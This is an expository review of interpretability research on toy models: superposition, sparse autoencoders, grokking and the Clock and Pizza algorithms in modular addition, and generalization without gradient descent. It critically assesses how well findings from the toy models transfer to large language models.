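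Researchers can also misinterpret the toy networks they train. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to compute the absolute values of many sparse features with fewer neurons than separate circuits would need, and other researchers have designed such shared circuits by hand. Braun and colleagues (2025) later trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. Its loss was lower than if it had handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, which they took as evidence that it was computing more functions than it had neurons.

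According to Shi and colleagues, later experiments undermined that reading. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) showed that the network's layout had added an extra term to the task, a linear mixture of the inputs, and that the advantage vanished when they removed it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained the network on the task without this term. With squared error, it handled half the features and ignored the others. When they raised the errors to the fourth power instead, which punishes large mistakes more heavily, the network spread its neurons over all the features. All these experiments used gradient descent, and the results changed with the task and the loss.

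### Overlap in language models

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, made the most quantitative attempt to apply the toy model to language models. They wanted to explain why a language model's loss falls so regularly as the model grows. They used the same autoencoder (a network trained to reproduce its own input) with up to 10,240 features. The features are equally important but differ in frequency, as words do.

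Under weak superposition, the toy network keeps only the most frequent features. The loss then depends on how often the dropped features occur, so how fast it falls as the network widens depends on the data. Under strong superposition, the network stores every feature, and the loss comes mainly from overlaps between the directions that represent them. When a space of m dimensions holds far more than m well-spread directions, the squared overlap between two of them is typically about 1/m. The loss should therefore also fall roughly as 1/m, and in the toy network it did for a wide range of frequency patterns. If a few features are far more common than the others, the loss falls faster.

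The next step was to look at four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with between about 100 million and 70 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature and examined the language-model head, the final table of weights, which has one row of m numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The average squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m. They then fitted the models' losses to this formula:

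L = C / m^α + constant

The constant represents the part of the loss that does not depend on model size. The fitted exponent α was 0.91 ± 0.04, while the toy model predicts 1. The exponent inferred from published figures for Chinchilla, another model family, was 0.88 ± 0.06.

The result about overlaps is weaker evidence than it looks. A vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens and the models are at most a few thousand dimensions wide, so the rows have to overlap unless most of them are zero. The average squared overlap between two random directions in m dimensions is also exactly 1/m, so a head with random weights would pass the same test.

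The exponent is less likely to arise by accident, but other mechanisms could produce it. Song and colleagues (2024) had derived a loss that falls as 1/m from a different toy model, in which many parts of a network do the same job and their errors average out. Liu and colleagues think that account mostly applies to networks with more parameters than they need. They also acknowledge that language models lose accuracy in processing text as well as in representing it, and that depth usually grows with width. Shi and colleagues accept that the fit supports an interpretation of the head, but note that it doesn't cover the intermediate layers or identify what causes the loss to fall. They suggest testing whether interference predicts the change in loss when someone alters the width or the statistics of the features.

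The toy network and language models also reach strong superposition in different ways. Liu and colleagues controlled the toy with weight decay, a standard training method that shrinks the weights a little at each step. For their main results under strong superposition, they reversed it, so that each step also pushed every feature's vector towards length one. With many more features than dimensions, this more or less forces the vectors to overlap. Language models show strong superposition without any such push. Liu and colleagues say they did not study why, but suggest that the loss function used for language models may be responsible. The toy may therefore be a good guide to the effects of strong superposition but of little use for understanding how training produces it, which is where training continuity was supposed to help most.

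In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) compared a toy network with a small one-layer language model, in which earlier work had found many weights between features that seemed to make no sense. They suspected that these weights were by-products of superposition, so they trained a toy with 100 features in 20 dimensions, where they could tell useful weights from accidental ones. The overall spread of weights looked like the language model's. When they trained a second toy from a different random start, the useful weights were large and positive in both toys, while the accidental weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. The language model had shown a similar pattern.

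However, Olah and colleagues already knew which patterns they wanted to reproduce. They stopped training early because this improved the match, and they had to design a more elaborate toy to make useful and accidental weights similar in size, as they are in the real model. The match shows that superposition *could* explain the patterns, but they would probably have found one even if the real cause were something else. They ask readers to treat the note like preliminary results at a lab meeting.

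### The same autoencoder on real text

If the shapes in the original toy model were a general product of training, they should still appear when the data changes. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) used the same autoencoder but replaced the invented features with words. The researchers split WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia text, into about 1.8 million chunks and recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each, treating each word as a feature that is either present or absent. They still had a complete list of the features, but the features now occurred together as words do.

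With 200 dimensions, the network placed words with related meanings near each other, in clusters of verbs, proper names or sports terms, instead of forming separate polytopes. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order. Other researchers had already found both kinds of structure in language models.

Interference can help when features are correlated. In the original toy model, the features are independent, so a leak from one into another is noise. In real text, a chunk that contains "December" is more likely than most to contain "Christmas," so a leak from "December" into the reading for "Christmas" is useful evidence. Prieto and colleagues found the same effect with the word "Beatles." The network reconstructed it very badly when it was the only word in the input, but in 81% of the test chunks that contained it, the other words improved the reconstruction.

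The ReLU was still needed. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear reading was enough to recover the 522 most frequent words, but 4,073 others needed a nonlinear one. The idea of storing extra features and filtering out the interference therefore held for real data, but the geometry did not. Elhage and colleagues had been doubtful about the geometry from the start. They had also tried simple correlations themselves and found that correlated features ended up side by side.

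This comparison is a problem for a strong version of the evidential view. The two toys share an architecture, a reconstruction loss and a training method, and both have training continuity with language models. Their geometries differ mainly because one has independent features and the other has correlated ones. Prieto and colleagues applied principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the main directions of variation in data, to the word records for the twelve months. This produced the same circle without a neural network. For this question, principal component analysis on correlated data would have been a better guide than a network trained on independent features.

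Training still made some difference. The clusters faded as Prieto and colleagues widened the network to 800 dimensions, and came back when they added weight decay. If a network stores d features separately and filters the interference, the sum of its squared weights is about d. If it uses the correlations instead, the sum can be as low as the number of dimensions, m. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so it favours the second solution. Someone could work this out on paper, but only if they considered weight decay as well as reconstruction error.

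A circle in a language model could have another cause, though. Prieto and colleagues show that circles can also appear with uncorrelated inputs if a network's calculations require something like an angle. Their network only reconstructs lists of words, and is very different from a model that writes sentences.

### How strong the evidence is in large models

Shi and colleagues, following Prieto and colleagues, define superposition strictly. The features' directions must overlap, and some procedure must be able to read each feature back accurately. Researchers can check both conditions in a toy network, but in a large trained network they first have to estimate the features and their directions, and then defend the estimate.

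Polysemantic neurons prompted the idea of superposition, but they are weak evidence for it. If two features have perpendicular directions, they don't interfere with each other. Yet when those directions lie at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, each neuron responds to both features, even though nothing is in superposition. Lecomte and colleagues found that accidents of initialization can also produce polysemantic neurons. Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes in a trained model.

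Researchers have tested the link to adversarial examples more directly. In the original toy model, vulnerability to these examples more than tripled as superposition formed. Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on synthetic data and found that attacks succeeded by exploiting overlaps between a network's directions. When they gave the network enough dimensions for every class, its directions became perpendicular and none of 1,000 attacks worked. They also found that attacks on image-recognition networks followed the pattern of interference more closely as the layer before the output got narrower.

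Two other groups studied networks trained to resist attack and got results that are hard to reconcile. If superposition causes the vulnerability, robust networks should store fewer features. Gorton and Lewis (2025) report indirect evidence for this, while Bereska and colleagues (2025) found that an estimated count of features can rise with robustness. Each group used a different proxy for the number of features. Shi and colleagues conclude that shared directions can cause vulnerability in controlled examples, but that how common this is in ordinary deep networks is still unknown.

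Elhage and colleagues predicted that mixture-of-experts models would have less superposition, because these models use only some of their neurons for each input and so can have more of them. Shi and colleagues found no direct test of this prediction.

I think large language models probably store more features than they have dimensions. The output head almost has to if tokens count as features, and superposition explains much of what researchers see elsewhere. There is much less evidence for any particular arrangement of the features, or for the claim that superposition causes scaling or adversarial examples.

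### Sparse autoencoders

The toy model also gave researchers a reason to build a tool for recovering features from a layer's activity, which should be possible if the layer stores many sparse features in overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues proposed this as one way of dealing with superposition, and noted that it was close to sparse coding, an established problem in neuroscience and computer science.

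A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to recover the features that a layer holds in superposition. It takes the layer's activity as input, spreads it over a larger set of units and then reconstructs the original activity. Its training loss penalizes using many units at once, so that ideally each unit represents one feature. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, first tried this on synthetic data with known features, and the sparse autoencoder recovered them almost exactly. Their first attempt on a small language model was inconclusive. Other groups later scaled the method up to frontier language models and found many units with recognizable meanings.

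Researchers still disagree about how closely the units of a sparse autoencoder match the model's own features. A sparse autoencoder can score well on the usual tests while splitting one feature of the model across several units. Korznikov and colleagues (2026), whom Shi and colleagues cite, constrained sparse autoencoders so that their directions barely moved from their random starting points. These scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations, so a high score on those evaluations is poor evidence that a sparse autoencoder has found the right directions.

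The theoretical results are mixed as well. Chen and colleagues (2025) proved that a variant of the method recovers the true features under certain assumptions about how the activity arises. Cui and colleagues (2025) found that, in the cases they analysed, the best possible sparse autoencoder recovers the true features only if those features are extremely sparse. The synthetic data in the Conjecture experiment were sparse by design, and nobody knows whether a language model's features are sparse enough. Even so, researchers have found the recovered units useful in some settings for detecting whether a concept is active in a model and for steering its behaviour.

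## Grokking in networks trained on modular addition

Researchers also train small networks to calculate, rather than only store and reproduce features as the superposition networks did. They use these networks to study what algorithm a network learns and how it learns it. The usual task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. For example, 10 + 3 modulo 12 is 1, because three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. Some networks first memorize the sums in their training data and get nearly all the others wrong. Much later in training, and often abruptly, they start getting the others right too. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

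We can look in a language model for both the algorithm these networks learn and their delayed jump in test accuracy. Both come from the same training runs, so comparing how well each transfers is a useful test of the evidential view.

### The delayed jump

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported the effect under this name. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025), it was discovered by accident when a researcher went on vacation and forgot to stop a training run.

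Power and colleagues used a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 parameters, not counting those that represent the input symbols. Each dataset was the complete table of an operation, such as x + y or x / y modulo 97. The network received every number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. It trained on a random share of the table and was tested on the rest.

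The best-known curve in "Grokking: Generalization Beyond Overfitting on Small Algorithmic Datasets" comes from a network trained on half the table for division modulo 97. The network reached near-perfect accuracy on the training half in under 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of learning the other half until about 100,000 steps, and took nearly a million to reach near-perfect accuracy on it.

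The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. When networks learned to combine permutations of five objects from 25 to 30% of the table, removing 1% of the training data raised the median time to generalize by 40 to 50%. With much more data, the two accuracy curves rose almost together. Weight decay more than halved the data needed compared with most of the other changes that Power and colleagues tried. They left it out of the famous run to emphasize how late generalization can begin.

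### The Clock algorithm

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered one of these networks in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a single-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using strong weight decay and 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on the remaining pairs stayed low until around step 10,000, when it rose to nearly 100%.

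The network was using an algorithm that Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, later named the Clock. For 10 + 3 modulo 12 it works like this:

1. Place the twelve numbers around a circle, 30° apart. The number 10 is then at 300° and 3 is at 90°.
2. Add the angles. The total is 390°, which is one full turn plus 30°.
3. Read off the number at 30°, which is 1.

A network can't store an angle on a circle as such, but it can store the point's coordinates, which are the cosine and sine of the angle. The number 10 becomes (0.5, −0.87) and 3 becomes (0, 1). Two school identities then give the coordinates of the sum:

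cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

sin(A + B) = sin A · cos B + cos A · sin B = −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

These are the coordinates of the point at 30°. The network gives each possible answer c a score, which is the cosine of the angle between this point and c's own place on the circle:

score(c) = cos(30° × (a + b − c))

The correct answer, 1, scores cos 0° = 1. Its neighbour, 2, scores cos 30° = 0.87, which is only 0.13 lower, so a little noise in the network could reverse their order.

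A second circle fixes this. Each number on it is 150° further round than the one before, five times the original step, so the circle has frequency 5. The neighbours of the correct answer are now 150° away from it and score −0.87. Adding the scores from the two circles gives the correct answer a total of 2 and its neighbours a total of 0.

| Distance from the correct answer | Score at frequency 1 | Score at frequency 5 | Total |
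|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 5 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 6 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The highest-scoring wrong answers are now two places away from the correct answer, which scores 1 higher than they do. Adding circles helps even more when there are 113 numbers, because neighbours at frequency 1 are only about 3° apart and the correct answer scores less than 0.002 higher than the ones next to it. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

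Several kinds of evidence supported this. A formula built from the five frequencies accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Deleting any one of the five from the output raised the loss sharply, while deleting everything except the five lowered it by 70%, so the rest of the output was mostly noise.

### What changes before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they used two measures to look for it at earlier points in training. The restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five key frequencies are left in its output, so it tracks how well the Clock works by itself. The excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed, so it tracks how well the network performs without the Clock.

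For the first 1,400 steps, the excluded loss fell together with the ordinary training loss, which means that the network was memorizing. Between steps 1,400 and 9,400, the training and test losses hardly moved, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall because the network was gradually coming to rely on the Clock. The sudden drop in test loss came only between steps 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed what was left of the memorized solution.

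*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes a theory by Varma and colleagues (2023) of why networks end up using the Clock instead of memorizing. Memorizing takes more weight for each additional example, while a general algorithm needs about the same amount for any number of examples, so weight decay favours the general algorithm above a threshold number of examples. Varma and colleagues used the theory to predict that a network that had already grokked would go back to memorizing if trained further on too few examples, and that some networks near the threshold would generalize late and only partly. They confirmed both predictions.

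Like the pencil-and-paper argument for superposition, this theory compares how well two solutions score on the training objective. It predicts which one training should favor, but not how long training will take to reach it. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are specific to one task and that they, too, have no general way to predict when a jump will come.

### The Pizza algorithm

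The Clock has to multiply coordinates, which a transformer's attention heads can do. To see what a network would do without that option, Zhong and colleagues trained a transformer to add modulo 59 with its attention fixed at a constant value, so that it had to rely on its ReLU layers. It still learned to add perfectly and still placed the numbers on circles, but it did not use the Clock.

Instead, it averaged the two points. In the twelve-hour example, the point halfway between 10 and 3 is (0.25, 0.07), in the direction of 15°. Doubling that angle gives 30°, the position of 1. The numbers 6 and 7 also add up to 1 modulo 12. Their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, at 195°, and doubling that gives 390°, which is the same as 30°. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum fall on one line through the centre, so the network only has to find which line a midpoint is closest to. The regions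 around these lines look like slices of pizza, hence the name.

This algorithm gives the right answer a much lower score when the two numbers are far apart on the circle, because their midpoint is closer to the centre. The midpoint of 6 and 7 is 0.97 from the centre, but the midpoint of 10 and 3 is only 0.26 from it. The numbers 1 and 7 are directly opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre itself and has no direction. The Clock algorithm gives the right answer the same score for all these pairs. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula for about 75%. One circle alone gave the right answer only 33% of the time, while three together gave it 91% of the time, because different circles fail on different pairs.

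Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with attention set at various levels between constant and normal. Below a certain level the networks mostly used the Pizza, and above it they mostly used the Clock. Wider networks switched at a higher level of attention. Many networks used neither method. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged their numbers in clean circles, as did between 6 and 12% of those with two to four layers. Others arranged them along a line or a twisted curve, which Zhong and colleagues left for future study.

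Gradient descent on the same task produces different algorithms in networks that differ only slightly. A language model differs from these toy networks far more than they differ from one another, so the fact that gradient descent also trained it gives us little reason to expect the Clock algorithm in particular before we examine the model.

### Addition in language models

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested three language models with between 6 and 8 billion parameters on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. This was ordinary addition, where 60 + 70 is 130, so the answers didn't wrap around as they do in modular addition.

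Still, the models represented numbers partly with circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark found patterns in GPT-J's internal activity that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, and one direction along which numbers steadily increase. A circle combined with a steady increase makes a helix, so they call the structure a generalized helix. Describing it takes nine quantities, one for the line and two for each of the four circles.

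Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the models *use* this structure by changing their internal states during the calculation. For example, if GPT-J is given 81 + 25, the experimenter replaces its internal state while it is processing 81 with the state it would have had for 37, then measures how much the score for 62, the answer to 37 + 25, rises. They did this with the real saved state and with several approximations to it. The table gives the average rise in the score at the layer where each version worked best.

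| What replaced the internal state | Rise in the score for the new answer |
|---|---|
| The real state | 8.34 |
| The helix | 7.21 |
| The circles without the line | 6.83 |
| The nine main directions of variation | 6.13 |
| A polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix had 86% of the effect of the real state and did better than a general-purpose summary of the same size. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the result isn't just due to the shape being flexible enough to fit anything.

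The experimenters also traced the calculation through GPT-J. A small set of attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copies the helices for the two numbers to the last token. The neurons in layers 14 to 18 turn these into a helix for the sum, and later layers turn that helix into an answer. With all but about 1% of the neurons held at their average values, GPT-J got 80% of the problems right. When the experimenters replaced the inputs of that 1% with helix-based formulas, the model kept roughly three quarters of that performance.

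Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use a form of the Clock, but they could not isolate how GPT-J gets from the helices for the two numbers to the helix for their sum. They suspect that it uses the trigonometric identities above. The Clock and the Pizza differ at this step, since both begin with circles for the two numbers and end with a circle for the sum. So there is strong evidence that GPT-J uses a circular method to add, but weaker evidence that it uses the Clock.

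The helix for the sum had a smaller causal effect in Llama, the most accurate of the three models, than in the other two. For integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, the helix did worse than the general-purpose summary, so the models probably represent numbers in other ways as well. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the models may use the Clock alongside other methods. Nikankin and colleagues (2024), who studied the same three models, argue that the models do arithmetic with many small rules of thumb held in particular neurons rather than a single algorithm.

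The circles also differ from those in the toy network. The frequencies in Nanda and colleagues' network have no obvious meaning. The periods in the language models match the way people write numbers, since a period of 10 tracks the last digit and a period of 2 tracks whether a number is even. The models could have learned these periods from text, which the toy network never saw.

### Grokking during pretraining

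Kantamneni and Tegmark studied models that were already trained, so we can't tell from their results whether the ability to add appeared suddenly after a long period of memorization. Some arguments about language models depend on a similar change. Beckmann and Queloz, for example, cite grokking as a first indication that training a model to predict the next token can lead it to do more than memorize text. But the networks in the grokking experiments saw the same small arithmetic table thousands of times, whereas a language model typically sees most of its text about once.

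In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) claim that grokking happens in language models. They examined ten snapshots spaced evenly through the pretraining of OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters. They had to adapt the definition of grokking, so they counted a piece of training text as memorized once the model's loss on it became low and stayed low. To measure generalization, they gave each snapshot light training in following instructions and then tested it on benchmark questions in mathematics, code, common sense and specialist knowledge.

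They report "local" grokking, which occurs within groups of data. They did not find a single jump across all the data, and say that this kind of grokking can't be found in language model pretraining. They grouped training texts by when the model memorized them and benchmark questions by when the model began to answer them consistently correctly, then matched the groups by similarity of content. In the matched groups they show for mathematics, accuracy on the questions jumped some time after the loss on the texts had levelled off. The delay was longer for texts the model memorized later.

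There are two problems with this as evidence of grokking. If we group questions by when the model starts to answer them reliably, each group's accuracy will rise at about that time, whatever the overall curve looks like. More seriously, OLMoE kept training on new text during the delay. The toy networks get no new data after memorization, which is why their late jump is so surprising. If OLMoE gets better at mathematics questions some time after memorizing certain mathematical texts, it may have learned from the texts that came next.

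Another finding by Li and colleagues is better supported. They tracked which of OLMoE's specialized parts, called experts, handled each text in each layer. As training continued, texts that the model had already memorized took increasingly similar routes through the experts, although the loss on those texts had levelled off. They also report that their measures of this change correlated strongly with benchmark results. The change in routing resembles what Nanda and colleagues saw between steps 1,400 and 9,400, when their network was reorganizing while its loss stayed flat.

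Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, doubt that grokking matters in practice. They say that it occurs mostly on small algorithmic datasets and weakens as the dataset grows, and that attempts to observe it in realistic conditions had failed. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, did produce grokking on images, language and molecules, but according to Jeffares and van der Schaar this required starting weights far larger than normal. Grokking also looks sudden partly because researchers plot accuracy, while the loss often changes less abruptly. Jeffares and van der Schaar object to explaining grokking as an isolated puzzle, but they still think it is worth studying as an extreme case on which to test general theories of learning, and they count Nanda and colleagues' progress measures among the benefits of studying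 it.

### How fragile the jump is

The jump is unreliable even in toy networks. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, trained a transformer with only 11,856 parameters on modular arithmetic and repeated each main experiment with ten or more random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a run. For addition modulo 10, two runs in ten reached 70% accuracy on unseen problems when trained without weight decay. Nine in ten did with a weight decay of 0.1, and none did with a weight decay of 1, the value that Nanda and colleagues used for their larger network.

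Then he changed only the number of processor threads. This alters the order in which the computer adds long lists of numbers, and so the rounding in the last decimal places. Out of 300 seeds, 49 switched between success and failure, but the total number of successes hardly changed (74 with one thread and 81 with four). The rounding affected which runs generalized, but he detected no effect on how many did. Three striking effects from his early runs, including an apparent limit on what the model could learn, disappeared when he used more seeds or changed the weight decay. He doesn't claim that large models are this sensitive to rounding.

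Ootani measured whether networks generalize, but his criterion doesn't require a long delay before they do. In the runs he plots, accuracy on unseen problems lagged only slightly behind training accuracy. His networks also did not arrange the digits in the circle expected from the Clock, though they had far fewer dimensions than Nanda and colleagues' network.

The choice of training examples can also determine whether a network groks. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026), Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues changed only how the addition table was split into training and test sums, keeping the network, the training method and the number of examples the same. The split is normally random, so about half the unseen sums appear in the training data with their numbers swapped. For example, the network might train on 3 + 10 and be tested on 10 + 3. Tian and colleagues instead kept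 each swapped pair on the same side of the split. In ten runs with different seeds, accuracy on the unseen sums stayed low throughout. Swapped pairs can't fully explain grokking, though, because the famous grokking curve came from division, where swapping the two numbers usually changes the answer.

### Shared training and the two outcomes

The circular representation transferred from the toy networks to language models, and so did the outline of an algorithm that uses it. The delayed jump in test accuracy has not clearly transferred, although a milder version, in which a model's internals change while its loss stays flat, may have. Gradient descent produced both the algorithm and the jump in the toy networks, and it also produced the language models, so the shared training method can't explain why the algorithm transferred better than the jump.

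The jump seems to depend on particular conditions of training. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, prove that it can occur in ridge regression, a linear model trained with weight decay, which has no Clock or anything like it. Suppose the model has more weights than training examples. The examples then determine only some combinations of the weights. The other combinations keep their random starting values, which do no harm on the training examples but spoil the predictions on new ones. Only weight decay acts on them, and at each step it multiplies them by

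1 − ηλ

where η is the step size, as before, and λ is the strength of the weight decay. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.001, each step removes one part in 10,000, so they take about 6,900 steps to halve, even if the model fitted its training examples in the first hundred. Halving λ doubles the wait. Xu and colleagues show that a small enough λ can make the delay as long as we like. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, even find grokking in Gaussian processes, a kernel method, so it isn't peculiar to neural networks.

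A model that fits a small dataset early and then trains on it many more times can show a delay like this. A language model trained on each text about once has much less opportunity to fit its training examples while failing on similar new ones. Comparing the toy network with a language model stage by stage, as Steel recommends, would show that the important difference is in how the data are used.

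The circles probably transferred because the toy and the language models both have to add, and circles suit anything that repeats, including the last digit of a number. This reason depends on the task, so it would apply equally to a network with hand-written weights. Training did contribute something, though, because Nanda and colleagues found the Clock in their network without having built it in, and Kantamneni and Tegmark started from it when they examined GPT-J. A hand-written Clock could have prompted the same investigation, but someone would first have had to think of it.

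## Small models made without gradient descent

All the toy networks described so far learned by gradient descent, so they can't show whether the results depended on it. To find out, we have to keep the task or the architecture and make the model without gradient descent. If the same behaviour still appears, the fact that language models are also trained by gradient descent is a weaker reason to expect the behaviour in them.

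### Grokking in a kernel machine

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, removed both the neural network and gradient descent from modular arithmetic. They used Recursive Feature Machines (RFMs), which here rely on a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. The machine predicts the answer for a new input from a weighted sum of its similarities to the training inputs. For arithmetic modulo p, each input x is a list of 2p numbers, all zero except for a 1 that marks the first number and a 1 that marks the second. One of the kernels was

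k(x, x′) = (xᵀMx′)²

where the feature matrix M sets how much each pair of positions counts. M starts as the identity matrix, and the machine then repeats two steps:

1. With M fixed, it solves a system of linear equations for the weights that reproduce every training answer exactly.
2. It measures how strongly the predictions respond to changes in each part of the input, averages this over the training examples, and builds a new M from the result.

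For a machine with a single output f, the second step is

G = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ, then M ← √G

G is called the average gradient outer product. It uses gradients of the prediction with respect to the *input*. Gradient descent uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and changes the weights to reduce the loss. An RFM never does this. Its training loss is already zero after the first fit, so there is no loss left to reduce.

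Mallinar and colleagues ran this on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 61. Training accuracy was 100% at every iteration. For about eight iterations, test accuracy stayed near zero and test loss hardly changed. Test accuracy then rose sharply to 100%.

We can see why by looking at M. At the start, xᵀMx′ just counts the numbers that two sums share. On the twelve-hour clock, 10 + 3 and 6 + 7 share none, so their similarity is zero although both equal 1. By the end, M contains circulant blocks, in which each row repeats the row above shifted one place to the right. An entry then depends only on the difference between its row and its column. If we keep only these blocks, the similarity between a + b and a′ + b′ comes from

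xᵀMx′ = c(a − b′) + c(a′ − b)

where c(d) is the entry for difference d. For 10 + 3 and 6 + 7, both differences are 3. For 10 + 3 and 6 + 8, which have different answers, they are 2 and 3. The two differences match exactly when the two sums have the same answer. If the values of c are random, with mean zero and variance one, the kernel averages 4 for sums with the same answer and 2 for the rest, so almost any circulant matrix helps. Mallinar and colleagues found this in practice too. An ordinary kernel machine that received random circulant features did better than the RFMs that had to learn theirs.

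They then trained networks with one hidden layer on the same tasks, using a variant of Adam, and found the same circulant blocks in the matrix W₁ᵀW₁ computed from the first layer's weights. For multiplication and division, the pattern appeared in both kinds of model only after they reordered the numbers by discrete logarithm, which turns multiplication into addition. In both, the matrices moved gradually towards their final form while the test loss was still flat, much as Nanda and colleagues' network changed internally before its test performance jumped.

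The evidence that the two use the same *algorithm* is weaker. Mallinar and colleagues proved that a kernel machine with suitable circulant matrices computes a version of the Clock. But the proof assumes that the machine trains on the whole table and has a separate matrix for each possible answer, so it doesn't explain how an RFM generalizes from part of the table.

This is probably the clearest result against a special role for gradient descent, because the delayed jump and the features both appeared without it. Mallinar and colleagues conclude that a general explanation of grokking can't depend on the size of a network's weights or on the optimizer. That follows if grokking has a single cause, but weight decay could still cause the delay in networks. The RFM is also not fully independent of neural networks. Earlier researchers proposed the average gradient outer product as the mechanism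 by which trained networks learn features, and then designed RFMs to give other models the same ability.

### What the addition table allows

Such different procedures might agree because the task allows few different solutions. In *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) considered every network of a given design that fits part of a modular addition table with the smallest possible weights, an idealized version of where training with weight decay ends up. They proved that even the worst of these networks gets nearly all the unseen sums right once the modulus is large enough, whatever fixed share of the table was used for fitting. They also proved that no method can reliably use part of a random Latin square, a table in which each symbol appears once in every row and column, to fill in the rest.

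The experiments used addition modulo 97 with scrambled labels, which hides the pattern from a human reader but preserves its structure. All 30 networks trained on these tables memorized them and then generalized, with a median final accuracy of 100%. The 24 networks trained on tables without that structure finished below 0.14%. The random training seed accounted for about 93% of the variation in when the first group generalized. The task seems to determine whether these networks generalize, while the timing depends mostly on the training run. On this account, another method that reached a smallest-weight solution would work as well as gradient descent. However, the theorem concerns the limit of large tables, and the experiments don't establish that the trained networks reached the smallest possible weights.

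### Guessing the weights

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) used ordinary networks and images and changed only the method of finding the weights. Their simplest method, Guess and Check, draws all the weights at random and repeats until the network classifies every training image correctly. With very few training images, methods that used no gradients reached test accuracies comparable to those of SGD. The proposed explanation, called the volume hypothesis, is that among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalize well fill much more of the space than those that don't, so a blind search will usually find one that generalizes well.

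Chiang and colleagues had to keep their experiments tiny. They used LeNet, an early image-recognition network, with a little over 10,000 parameters and between 2 and 32 training images from two classes. A network that labelled images at random would get 16 of them right once in 65,536 attempts on average, and 32 of them once in about 4.3 billion. Real networks' labels aren't quite that random, but the number of attempts needed still grows exponentially with the number of images.

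Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, showed that the comparison had also put SGD at a disadvantage. They collected 2,000 LeNets from each method that correctly classified the same 16 training images of handwritten 0s and 7s. With the starting weights that Chiang and colleagues had used, drawn evenly from −1 to 1, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guessing. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%, while guessing stayed about the same. Large starting weights produce large outputs, so as soon as the network classifies every training image correctly, the loss and its slopes become tiny and SGD practically stops. Guessing isn't affected, because rescaling a layer of this network changes the size of its outputs but not which class it predicts.

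These results partly support both sides. Guessing did much better than the 50% expected by chance, so the architecture provides a good deal of the generalization by itself. But properly initialized SGD cut the error rate from 17.2% to 3.7%. Peleg and Hein also found that making the networks wider improved SGD's results and left those of guessing mostly unchanged, which suggests that SGD contributes too. Both methods did similarly worse with deeper networks, which suggests that this effect comes from the architecture.

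Theorists have since found cases where generalizing requires gradient descent and cases where it doesn't. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied matrix factorization, a simplified network that reconstructs a table of numbers by multiplying several tables of weights. They proved that, for some activation functions, Guess and Check gets worse as the network widens, until it does no better than weights drawn without using the data. Others had already proved that gradient descent does well in this setting. As far as Alexander and colleagues knew, this was the first proven case in which a network with more weights than it needs requires gradient descent to generalize. They also proved that, with no activation function and suitably normalized weights, Guess and Check approaches perfect generalization as the network gets deeper.

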